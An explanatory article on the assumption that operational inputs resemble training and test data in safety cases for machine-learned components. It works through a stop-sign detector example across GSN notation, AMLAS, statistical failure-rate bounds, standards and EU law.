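# The assumption that operational data resembles training data in machine learning safety arguments

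## Safety arguments, data sets and the assumption that links them

A machine-learned component is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers run a training algorithm that adjusts the component until it handles a set of examples well, then measure its error rate on other examples that they held back. If the component is to go into a car or a medical device, the makers also have to argue that the system is acceptably safe, and they usually rely heavily on the measured error rate. But that rate indicates how the component will perform on the road or in the hospital only under the resemblance assumption, which is that the inputs there resemble the examples.

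Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the assumption that operational data resembles training data the "closed-world assumption", and note that developers often make it. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) lists it as an assumption underlying statistical machine learning, and adds that developers often collect their data in a totally different way from how the system will receive its inputs. For example, a self-driving car may have learned from data collected in different weather or in another country. The assumption is harder even to state for a language model, because its developers trained it on a large part of the web and its users can type anything.

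*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that has to stop at intersections with a stop sign. A learned component decides whether each picture from a camera shows such a sign. The dangerous error is a miss, in which the component reports no sign without warning that it might be wrong, and the car drives through. Kläs and colleagues set a target of at most 0.002 for the probability of such a miss on public streets in Germany, which is two signs in a thousand.

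### The safety case and its notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write it, and independent assessors and certification authorities read it and try to pick holes in it. Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the elements. For the stop-sign component, a minimal diagram might contain these:

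| Element | What it holds | Stop-sign component |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, which needs support from further goals or from evidence | "On public streets in Germany the component misses at most 2 stop signs in 1,000." |
| Strategy | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it | Argument from a statistical test |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | The test report |
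| Context | Information that fixes the scope or the meaning of a claim | A description of the streets that count |
| Assumption | A statement that the author takes as true without support | "The test images are distributed like the images the camera will take in use." |

A goal with nothing under it is unfinished, and a reviewer will send it back. A context limits the author's claim but doesn't support it, and a reviewer can object only that the limits are too tight for the intended use. The Working Group's example of an over-constrained argument is "The system is safe on Tuesdays". An assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", in the standard's words, so it can be false and the diagram contains no support for it.

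The same phrase can state either a context or an assumption. As a context, "good lighting conditions" limits the claim to good light, so the claim does not cover what happens at dusk. If the phrase is an assumption, it means the developers expect that nobody will use the system at dusk. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of an object classifier whose developers expect good light, and treats this expectation as a key assumption that engineers must record and then monitor in operation.

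Both elements apply to the entire argument beneath the goal they are attached to, so the author need not repeat them. One assumption, in an oval near the top of a large diagram, can therefore condition every claim under it. If that assumption is false, those claims may still be true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe them.

In practice, people who write safety arguments blur the line between context and assumption. The Working Group warns against writing "System has no common mode failures" in a context box under a failure-rate claim, because that sentence belongs in an assumption. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, found that the authoritative definitions allow several readings of the same box. A box labelled "Control System Definition" could be read as identifying the system the claim is about, pointing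 to a document, or asserting that the system in use matches the definition. Only the last reading gives a reviewer something to check, and Graydon thinks the standard's own rules exclude it. But he also shows that in one proposed style of safety argument, attaching a context amounts to an implicit claim that the thing referred to has every property the argument below needs.

Safety arguments commonly put data sets in context boxes, which can hide assumptions. The template in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) also puts data sets in context boxes, but it requires a separate argument for confidence in each box. Without that argument, a box reading "Test data: 100,000 images" introduces the resemblance assumption without stating it.

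### Why engineers test a learned component statistically

For ordinary software, an engineer can start from a specification, trace each requirement to the code and check it. Nobody can write a full specification for the stop-sign component, because it would have to state whether each possible grid of pixel values shows a stop sign. The developers instead supply pictures labelled with the right answers. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that such data "encode the requirements". But a data set "at best provides an incomplete description of the problem", as Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) write in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*.

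Mathematical proof fills few of these gaps. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's answer to one image survives small changes to that image, but Zhao and colleagues argue that such proofs are not enough on their own to justify a safety claim for the whole system. The remaining option is to count the network's errors on a sample.

An error rate is a slightly odd measure for software, because software does not fail at random. Kläs and colleagues point out that a program in the same state always gives the same output to the same input, and that existing safety standards therefore set no probabilistic targets for software. The randomness comes from the input, since nobody knows which sign a car will meet next, in what light, or how dirty it will be. "The component misses 0.2% of stop signs" means that in 0.2% of encounters with stop signs, the input is one that the component gets wrong.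 Kläs and colleagues defend probabilistic targets for learned components on the grounds that faults are likely to remain after development and that good techniques exist for estimating how often operation will trigger them.

A failure rate therefore depends on both the component and the stream of inputs it receives. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the same point about software in general in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, where they call reliability a "user-centred" property that depends on what the end users do.

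The algorithm fits the component to the training data. Developers keep the test data out of training and use them for measurement. The operational data are the inputs the component receives once the cars are on the road, and engineers may have very few of them or none when they write the safety case. Safety work often adds an independent verification set. In Picardi and colleagues' process, an assurance team gathers this set, looking for difficult and rare cases, and withholds it from the developers until the final model exists. The set is useful for exposing faults but gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, because hard cases are more common in it than on the road.

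### Distributions, and the two halves of the assumption

A distribution is a list of everything that can turn up, together with how often each thing does. A coarse one for the stop-sign camera might read: 80% of signs by day, 20% at night. In the finest version each entry is a single image with its correct answer. Write *x* for the image and *y* for the answer; then P(x, y) is the probability that the next case to arrive is image *x* with correct answer *y*. It splits into two factors:

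P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often image x occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely y is to be the correct answer for that image. More night driving changes P(x) but not P(y | x).

Each possible image has some probability of occurring in use, and software engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues define the failure rate as the sum of these probabilities over all the images that the component gets wrong.

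Let P_train, P_test and P_op be the distributions of the training, test and operational data. The resemblance assumption is that all three are the same, or nearly so. It has two parts, which serve different purposes.

The training half of the assumption is that the training distribution, P_train, is close to the operational distribution, P_op. This gives a reason to expect the component to work at all, because a training algorithm reduces errors where examples are plentiful and has little information where they are missing.

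The assumption about test data is that P_test is close to P_op. It lets engineers claim that a failure rate measured in the laboratory will also hold on the road.

Ordinary practice does not ensure that either the training data or the test data resembles the operational data. Developers usually collect one set of images and split it at random, which makes P_train and P_test alike by construction, "but the relationship to the operational data is unknown" (*Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, 2018). For safety-critical systems, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) recommends first specifying the distribution of the test data from the environment in which the system will operate, then collecting data to match it.

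Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the stop signs that cars encounter in operation appear by day and 20% at night. A component trained on images in the same proportions misses 0.1% of signs by day and 0.9% at night. A component trained only on daytime images also misses 0.1% by day, but it misses 5% at night.

| Training images | Test images | Miss rate in the test | Miss rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
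| 80% day, 20% night | 80% day, 20% night | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| Day only | 80% day, 20% night | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| 80% day, 20% night | Day only | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Day only | Day only | 0.10% | 1.08% |

Neither component meets the 0.2% target, so neither should be used on the road. Both fail when the test images follow the proportions found in use, and both pass when the test images are all from daytime, although one was trained on a representative sample of road scenes and the other on no night scenes. Randomly splitting a single daytime collection into training and test sets produces the bottom row, where the true rate is nearly eleven times the measured one.

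A bigger test would not have helped. The margin of error around a measured rate shrinks as the sample grows, but it accounts only for chance in which images were drawn from P_test. A million daytime images would give a very precise estimate of the miss rate in daytime, but not in other conditions.

Developers may, by contrast, deliberately use training data that doesn't resemble operational data. Ashmore and colleagues note that adding training samples that are highly unlikely to occur in use can help, such as correctly labelled images crafted to fool the component. They also describe duplicating examples of a scarce class to balance the set. Both practices make P_train differ more from P_op, but neither harms the safety argument, because the failure rate is calculated using only the finished component and the test. A poor match between training data and use is a reason to expect a bad component,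 but the calculated failure rate is suspect when the test data poorly matches use, whatever the component is like.

The miss rate figure also becomes outdated when the component's use changes. If the component trained on mixed data is put in a delivery fleet that meets 60% of its stop signs at night, its miss rate rises from 0.26% to 0.58% with no change to the software.

The textbook form of the assumption also requires each case to be independent of the ones before it. Images from a camera on a moving car constantly violate this, since neighbouring frames show the same sign, and a thousand frames may show only a few dozen signs. Zhao and colleagues report a belief that dependence between successive demands on a system has a negligible effect when failures are rare, and say that this belief needs further study. They regard changes in the operational profile as the major challenge for any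 argument from field testing.

### The operational design domain and the data

"Public streets in Germany" is an operational design domain, a description in words of the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. Kläs and colleagues call this the "target application scope". It defines which conditions are included but doesn't include how often each occurs. A street in France lies outside this domain. The component may well read French stop signs correctly, since they look much like German ones, but the makers have made no claim that it does, and the test doesn't support one.

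The distribution of a data set depends on what people photographed. All the images in the day-and-night example come from public streets in Germany, but the component trained on daytime images scored 1.08% on one set of them and 0.10% on another. Establishing the test half therefore requires showing both that every test image lies inside the domain and that the images occur in the right proportions.

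Hodge and colleagues draw the difference as nested regions. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside it, but the component may never have learned the sign. Hodge and colleagues also mark a further gap for signs the component failed to learn because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

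A verbal description such as "public streets in Germany" also leaves open what can happen to the image before it reaches the component. Ashmore and colleagues count a fly on the lens among the inputs to expect in normal operation, but put a cracked lens in a separate class, inputs that arise when another part of the system fails. The description does not specify whether either case is included, and a data set may contain no example of either.

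A faded stop sign with a sticker across the letters, at a junction in a German village, is clearly inside the domain. If one stop sign encounter in 10,000 is like this, a random test sample of 2,000 images will probably contain none, and a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the component misses every one, they add 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate, a twentieth of what the target allows, so the goal in the safety case can still be true. But the component gives the same answer to the same image, so a car that passes that junction every day, and meets nearly the same image each time, could miss the sign every day.

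## How published argument patterns and standards state the assumption

A safety case can handle the resemblance assumption in several ways, which require different amounts of work. Recording it as an assumption in a GSN diagram takes one sentence, but stating it as a goal requires evidence. Monitoring it in operation requires equipment and staff for as long as the system runs. Published guidance uses all three approaches, and often applies different ones to different parts of the assumption.

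### The AMLAS pattern

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), from the University of York, sets out a process for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component itself. It has six stages, from scoping to deployment, and each has an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks that developers fill in for their own system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same researchers' revised version of AMLAS to a stop-sign detector. The paper deals mainly with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer, and excludes large language models in a footnote.

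The top goal is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Context boxes beside it describe the environment, the system and the component. The pattern's one assumption is that the engineers responsible for the whole system gave the component the right safety requirements. No other pattern in the 2025 version contains an assumption element, so none of the diagrams has an assumption oval about data.

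The argument introduces the data at a lower goal, which is that the model satisfies its machine-learning safety requirements. For the stop-sign detector, one such requirement is a minimum score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed bounding boxes. This goal has one context box for the model and another for three data sets: development data for training, internal test data, and verification data that the assurance team keeps from the developers.

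A small black square, called an assurance claim point, sits on the line between the goal and the data box. It marks an assumption, in this case that the data are suitable, which the developers must support with a separate argument. Burton and Herd (2023) write in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that such an argument must give grounds for the assumption, identify the remaining doubts, and show that those doubts are too small to cause concern.

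The argument behind the data box starts from the goal that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two goals support it. The first is that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible, supported by a written justification. The second is that the data sets meet those requirements, which the developers check by examining the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

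AMLAS requires developers to argue that their data suit the environment, but it places this argument beside the main safety argument rather than underneath it. A reviewer who follows the main diagram from the goal down to the test results never passes through the data argument, and the diagram looks the same even if the data argument is weak.

Developers also have to write down their assumptions about the operating environment, and AMLAS has several places for them:

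- The data requirements must state the assumptions about the environment.
- If an assumption turns up while the engineers are writing the safety requirements, they must add it to the environment description or turn it into a further requirement.
- If the developers reuse an existing data set, they should record in a data generation log why it is relevant to the new setting.
- After deployment, someone must monitor the key assumptions and have a way to limit the risk if one of them fails.

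The example for monitoring is a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when the light falls below the level specified in the environment description.

The distribution of inputs is harder to measure than a light level. AMLAS mentions statistical checks that inputs stay close to the training distributions, but only in an advisory note, so a developer can comply without making them. The stricter 2025 version requires developers to record, in a deployment assumptions log, what they assume about the distribution of inputs in operation and how they will recognise use outside the intended scope. A goal in the deployment pattern is the claim that any violation of the logged assumptions will be "acceptably managed".

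The stop-sign example shows that a developer can argue that data requirements are met without addressing every difference between the data and the roads where the system will be used. The detector is for British roads, and it must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one. The data requirements include that the images be sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera, and that every road sign in them be one found on UK roads. But the images come from Germany, and from a different camera. Paterson and colleagues answer that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution, and that the developers will remove images of signs that Britain doesn't use. This doesn't address differences between the roads. Germans drive on the right and put their stop signs there, while British stop signs are on the left.

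None of these requirements covers how often each kind of input occurs in use. The example requires equal numbers of images of each sign in the highway code, although no road has signs in equal numbers. The verification data deliberately over-represent difficult cases. The goal about test data does not specify proportions either, because it only requires the data to be sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context. A detector that finds the sign in 95% of the verification frames may therefore do better or worse on the road.

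### Three conditions that need evidence

Kläs and colleagues reviewed the published argument structures, AMLAS among them, and found two ways of treating data quality. Some took a suitable data set as given, and others had developers document its defects. None included a way to estimate how far the defects would change the measured failure rate. Their own proposal rests on three conditions that the test data must meet:

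- The data are unseen, meaning that nobody used them to train or tune the component.
- The inputs are representative of the intended scope. In the notation of the previous section, P_test(x) is close to P(x) within the operational design domain.
- The data have the right relation between inputs and outcomes, so P_test(y | x) is close to P(y | x) within the domain.

Since P(x, y) is the product of P(x) and P(y | x), assuming representative inputs and correct outcomes amounts to assuming that the test data resemble operational data inside the domain. Kläs and colleagues assign a separate probability to use outside the domain. The test data must also be unseen, because if developers have tuned the component on the test images, its score on them will be too high even when the images perfectly represent road conditions.

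Each condition can fail in ordinary work. Collectors may take photographs where it is convenient, or labellers may mislabel images. If a labeller marks a half-hidden stop sign as "no stop sign" and the component also misses the sign, the test counts a dangerous miss as a correct answer. Such errors are likely to coincide, because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the component too.

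For this reason, Kläs and colleagues want the three conditions to be "modeled as claims and justified by evidences". In GSN, each condition would then be a goal instead of an assumption.

It is less clear what evidence would be sufficient. A familiar argument is that the developers reduced a problem as far as was reasonably practicable. Kläs and colleagues do not consider this sufficient for data quality. They write that in most real projects, data with only negligible defects would cost far more than is reasonable. They would prefer that developers estimate the size of each defect and include it in the calculated risk.

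Kläs and colleagues quantify data errors only for wrong labels, where several people can label the same images and their disagreement gives an error rate. They leave biased and incomplete data sets to later work. A similar check for a biased sample would compare the test images with images from operation, which the developers may not have yet. The argument therefore includes the claim that the inputs are representative, but Kläs and colleagues give no method for quantifying its failure.

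### Contracts and the specification paradox

Simon Burton, a safety researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, and his colleagues proposed in 2017 to argue safety in the form of a contract. The developers guarantee certain behaviour as long as certain assumptions hold. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, starts from the strict form, that for all inputs the model M fulfils its guarantees G under the assumptions A. In symbols:

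for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For the stop-sign component, the assumption A might require that the sign is within 80 metres and that the light is above a stated level, and the guarantee G might require that the component reports the sign. If A is false for some input, the component can give any answer without breaking the contract. The engineers who build the component into the car must then ensure that such inputs are rare or harmless. The advantage of this form is that it makes clear who has to deal with which inputs.

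Burton then weakens the strict form, since perfection is neither achievable nor necessary. Developers need only a high enough probability of success for a given distribution of inputs in the operational design domain, and they estimate that probability from a finite sample.

The distribution cannot be added to A as another clause, because each clause of A applies to a single image. A sensor can check whether the light is good in one image, but no single image can violate the assumption that images in use occur in the same proportions as the test images. Checking that takes thousands of images. The delivery fleet in the previous section met more stop signs at night than the test allowed for. Every image could satisfy every clause of A, and the miss rate would still more than double.

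Burton attaches assurance claim points to both parts of the argument. One concerns the assumptions about the inputs, for example whether everyone agrees on what counts as a pedestrian and where pedestrians can appear. He thinks developers can often define this only in words, which leaves severe uncertainty. He proposes either simplifying the requirement, so that the component has to detect any obstacle, human or not, or restricting the operational design domain.

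The other claim point concerns whether the test results represent performance in the field. Burton grades the doubts about this on a four-level scale that Burton and Herd take from the economist Sheila Dow. Doubt about the statistical confidence in the test result is at level 2, and a confidence interval can express it. Doubts about whether the assumptions used to extrapolate from the test to the field are valid are at levels 3 and 4, where the evidence may be incomplete or people may not understand the process that generates the inputs. A bigger test from the same source helps only with the level 2 doubt.

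Burton also warns of a "specification paradox". Developers use representative data in place of a specification they cannot write, but a safety argument still has to state the conditions under which the component is safe. If they use data from the same distribution for this too, the data serve as both the specification and the check on it.

If nobody photographs stop signs covered in snow, the component never learns to recognize them, and testing cannot reveal the gap because the test set has none either. With a written requirement that mentions snow, a tester could notice that the component does not handle it.

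Engineers can reduce the problem by writing down some of the conditions independently of the data. Under the AMLAS process, experts list the ways in which inputs can vary, and the developers check the data sets against the list. This restores a partial specification, limited to the conditions the experts remember to include. The list for the 2025 stop-sign example has rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, but not snow. A similar example in the 2021 document includes light and heavy snow. Both lists are only illustrations, but a data set that fully satisfied the later one might contain no snow.

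### An objective for when resemblance fails

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), whose working group maintains the GSN standard, also publishes safety objectives for autonomous systems. One objective is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." Developers have to design the system to detect such inputs and respond safely, but they do not have to show that the inputs never arrive. The system might reuse the last good input, take a value from another sensor, or declare the component's answer invalid.

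The 2020 edition referred to "training, test and verification data". The Club shortened this to "training inputs" in a later edition because the older phrase implied supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards, so it has no fixed data sets of that kind.

The new wording fits more systems, but it misses a case for the stop-sign component. An image can resemble the training data and still be unlike anything in the test data. The component may well handle such an image, but no one has measured whether it does. The Club's discussion of the objective still refers to all three data sets, so a careful developer would check images against all three.

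The Club separates this objective from the objective that developers protect against the adverse effects of distribution shift, because a shift can be harmless. For example, if developers balance the training data with synthetic images of a rare sign, the training and operational distributions differ, but every image on the road is still of a kind the component saw in training.

The Club expects developers to provide evidence that they have met each objective, or to argue why a superficial treatment is enough for their system. It does not yet regard the objectives as proven in use.

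### Standards and law

Standards bodies and legislators mostly state the assumption as a requirement on data sets. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, was still a proposal when Kläs and colleagues wrote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which can precede a full standard. Under it, carmakers set requirements for their data sets, including how representative they must be, and analyse how shortcomings in the data could lead to harm. They also write an assurance argument that includes the data requirements.

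The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to stating the assumption in statistical form. Its machine-learning guidance of March 2024 defines a data set as representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to the actual inputs of the intended application. The data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain. An aircraft maker that follows the guidance, which is not binding, has to show both that the data include the right conditions and that the conditions occur in roughly the right proportions. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

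Article 10 of the EU AI Act is binding law for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. The article therefore addresses the resemblance assumption for both training and test data, but it gives no measure of how representative the data must be. Providers must also formulate their assumptions about what the data measure and represent.

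The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to sectoral rules, so Article 10 does not directly bind the maker of the stop-sign component. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for the systems Article 10 does cover until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

| Source | Where the assumption appears | What the developer has to do | Status in late 2026 |
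|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS (2021) | Context box for the data, with a separate data argument | Argue that the data are sufficient; state and monitor key assumptions about the environment | Voluntary guidance |
| Paterson and colleagues | The same, plus a log of deployment assumptions | Also record the expected distribution of inputs and manage violations | Journal version of AMLAS |
| Kläs and colleagues | Three claims about the test data | Give evidence for each claim and estimate the effect of defects | Research proposal |
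| Burton | Conditions of a contract, and claim points on the inputs and test results | Justify the conditions and the step from test to field | Research proposal |
| Safety Critical Systems Club | An objective for inputs that do not resemble the training inputs | Detect such inputs and respond safely | Voluntary guidance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements on data sets | Specify how representative the data must be and analyse shortcomings | Published specification, not law |
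| EASA guidance | Definitions of representative and complete data | Show similar proportions and sufficient coverage | Non-binding; consultation on detailed specifications opened in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Legal duty on training, validation and testing data | Use sufficiently representative data suited to the setting of use | In force, but duties for high-risk systems start in 2027 and 2028 |

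## Calculating a field failure rate from a test result

To claim a failure rate on the road, an engineer starts from the number of failures in a test and adds allowances for the ways use can differ from the test. If the resemblance assumption holds perfectly, no allowances are needed. Kläs and colleagues start from this ideal case for the stop-sign component and add the allowances one at a time, so each departure from the assumption takes up a measurable part of the target failure rate.

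They require the target of 0.002 to hold at a confidence level of 0.9999, so a component whose true miss probability is above the target has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test.

### The ideal case

Suppose the test set contains 100,000 images of stop signs, drawn at random from the images that cars will encounter in use. A component with a miss probability of 0.002 would miss 200 of them on average. Kläs and colleagues calculate that a component has to miss fewer than 149 to pass, which is a measured miss rate of just under 0.15%.

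Engineers use the number of misses to calculate an upper bound, t, on the miss probability at the chosen confidence level. With 148 misses, t is about 0.002, and the component just passes. A component can also pass a smaller test, but fewer misses are allowed. In a test of 4,601 images, it may not miss any.

These figures treat each image as an independent draw. Suppose instead that the test set consists of ten successive frames of each of 10,000 signs, and that the component gets all ten frames of a sign right or all ten wrong. The test then has only 10,000 independent draws, and the component may miss at most five signs (50 images).

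### Use outside the scope

Cars do not always stay on German streets. Let p be the probability that the next stop sign a car meets lies outside the scope, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or because Germany has redesigned its signs. There are infinitely many inputs outside the scope, and nobody can test a representative sample of them, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. The probability of a dangerous miss is then at most

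t · (1 − p) + p = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − p)

The product on the right is the probability that all goes well: the sign lies inside the scope, and the component recognises it.

With p = 0.0005, or one sign in 2,000, the target requires t to be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), which is about 0.0015. The component may then miss only about 105 of the 100,000 images. As p grows, the test has to become larger and the component better:

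| Share of signs outside the scope (p) | Largest allowed t | Test images needed if the component misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | about 4,600 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | about 6,100 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | about 18,400 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0001 | about 92,000 |
| 0.0020 | 0 | no number is enough |

Once p reaches 0.002, use outside the scope accounts for the whole target. A test without misses makes t small but never zero, so no amount of testing can then support the claim. A car that spends just one day a year in France, and meets stop signs there as often as at home, passes this threshold, because 0.27% of its stop signs are outside the scope.

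Assuming that the component always fails in France is pessimistic. To get a better figure, the developers would have to test it on French signs, and then they might as well add France to the scope.

Statistics alone usually cannot determine p. In the example, Kläs and colleagues base it on past vehicle locations, recorded images, the rate at which traffic signs have changed, and expert judgement, which should err on the pessimistic side. They also let p rise over time, so a safety case that holds in the first year can fail in a later one.

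### Credit for warnings and deductions for wrong labels

The target applies only to misses without a warning. If the component flags an answer as doubtful, the car can slow down or ask the driver to take over. Let d be the share of misses that the component flags. In the example, the component has misses on about 200 test images and flags 85 of them, which gives a lower bound on d of about 0.30 at the same confidence level.

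Kläs and colleagues then bound the probability of a dangerous miss by t · (1 − p − d) + p, which raises the allowed t from 0.0015 to 0.0021. The exact expression is

t · (1 − p) · (1 − d) + p

Their version subtracts t · d for flagged misses, but flagged misses inside the scope make up only t · d · (1 − p), so their bound is too low by t · d · p. Here that gap is about 0.0000003, and the allowed t is 0.0021444 in their version and 0.0021439 in the exact one. The difference stays negligible as long as p is below 0.002.

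More seriously, d comes from the test images, as t does. If they include no night scenes, the developers don't know how often the component misses signs at night or how often it flags those misses. Each of the two bounds also has its own chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has a guaranteed confidence of 0.9998 instead of 0.9999.

The car can also detect when it has left the scope. Kläs and colleagues assume that driving abroad accounts for half of the out-of-scope cases and that a GPS check catches 99% of these, which raises the allowed t to 0.0025. They also recommend statistical detectors of unfamiliar images but leave them out of the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of out-of-scope images on which to measure them.

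Wrong labels in the test data reduce the allowance. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the worst case is that every wrong label hides a real miss. The developers then have to add 0.001 to the measured bound, and the number of misses in the ideal case has to stay below 64 instead of 149. The same deduction applies at each later step:

| What the calculation includes | Allowed t with perfect labels | Allowed t if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong |
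|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Warnings about possible misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Position check by GPS | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the second row, wrong labels and use outside the scope together use up three quarters of the target, even if the component makes no errors. The table has no row for test images that all lie inside the scope but occur in the wrong proportions.

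### Weighting by the operational profile

Suppose a component misses 0.1% of stop signs by day and 1% at night, and the target is a miss rate of at most 0.2%. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images gives an overall miss rate of 0.55%, far above the target. If cars encounter only 5% of stop signs at night, the miss rate in the field is 0.145%, which meets the target, but at 20% it rises to 0.28%, which is too high. The component meets the target as long as cars encounter fewer than about 11% of stop signs at night.

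An engineer who knows the operational profile can correct the test result by weighting each test image by the probability of that kind of image in use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose the test has 5,000 day images and 5,000 night images, but only 5% of images in use are taken at night. Each day image then gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each night image gets 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. If the component misses 5 by day and 50 at night, the weighted number of misses is 5 × 1.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 14.5. Dividing by the 10,000 test images gives a field failure rate of 0.145%.

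This correction fails if the test contains no night images, because calculating the weight for night would mean dividing by zero. It also assumes that the night images in the test resemble the nights that the cars drive through, so the groups have to capture what makes images hard. Suppose that the night rate of 1% is an average of 0.5% on lit streets and 1.5% on unlit ones, which the test contains in equal numbers. A rural fleet that encounters 90% of its night signs on unlit roads would miss 1.4% of those signs.

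Engineers never know exactly how likely each input is in operation. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving. Engineers instead divide the number of failures by the number of tests, which gives every tested input the same weight.

The developers can estimate the profile from a record of use, but a short record leaves a wide range of plausible values. If a trial car has met 100 stop signs, 5 of them at night, the true share at night could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 11%. At 11%, the example component only just meets its target. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems made of several language models, includes this kind of uncertainty in its reliability estimate. Its method divides the possible tasks into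 classes and estimates the share of each from a usage log. When the log is short, the assessor seldom has good grounds for any single prior belief about usage, so the method uses a set of such beliefs.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers how assessors infer the reliability of driving software from its past operation. If the data lack detail, assessors can overestimate its reliability even when they try to use the data conservatively.

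### Why tests that look for failures give a different number

An assurance team gathers its verification set to expose faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes this debug testing from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use. The paper compares them to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, but an examiner who wants to know how the candidate will drive needs conditions more like ordinary traffic.

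The number of faults that debug testing finds is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The same test result can imply different field failure rates. Suppose an assurance team gathers 2,000 pictures of dirty, half-hidden or badly lit stop signs, and the component misses 5% of them. If one sign in 100 on the road is like this, these misses add 0.05 percentage points to the field failure rate, well within a target of 0.2%. If one sign in ten is like this, they add 0.5 points, and the component exceeds the target however well it handles ordinary signs.

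Testers can oversample hard cases and still estimate the field rate if they know by how much they oversampled. The half-and-half test set oversamples night images in this way. Zhao describes the general technique, importance sampling, in which testers try failure-prone cases more often than they occur in the field and then reweight the outcomes. A team that searches for pictures likely to fool the model cannot reweight its results, because it has no record of how probable each picture was, either in the search or on the road.

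### A reliability model built from small cells

Day and night are very broad groups. Dong and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to regions of the input space so small that every image in a region should have the same correct answer. They call these regions cells. Their model estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong, in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells. The size comes from the smallest distance between two known examples with different labels, since a cell smaller than that should not contain two classes.
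2. Estimate how often an input in use falls into each cell, by smoothing the recorded data points into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the classifier gets wrong, by trying many random inputs from the cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

The failure probability is the sum of Op_i · λ_i over all cells i, where Op_i is cell i's share of operation and λ_i is the error rate in that cell.

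Dong and colleagues first apply this to an artificial problem in which each input is a point in a square, divided into 250 × 250 cells. The average error rate over all cells is 0.30%. Weighting by the operational profile raises it to 0.49%, because the classifier's errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most common.

The ordinary test error on the same problem is 1.8%, nearly four times the model's estimate. If the data represent operation, as the model assumes, both figures estimate the same probability and should agree. One likely cause of the gap is the treatment of cells that contain no data. For these cells, Dong and colleagues take the classifier's most frequent answer as the correct one, so a region where the classifier is consistently wrong counts as almost free of errors. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where such regions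 exist. The gap is largest on the artificial data set with the sparsest data (8.0% test error against an estimate of 0.83%) and smallest on the densest (0.79% against 0.52%), as one would expect if empty cells cause it.

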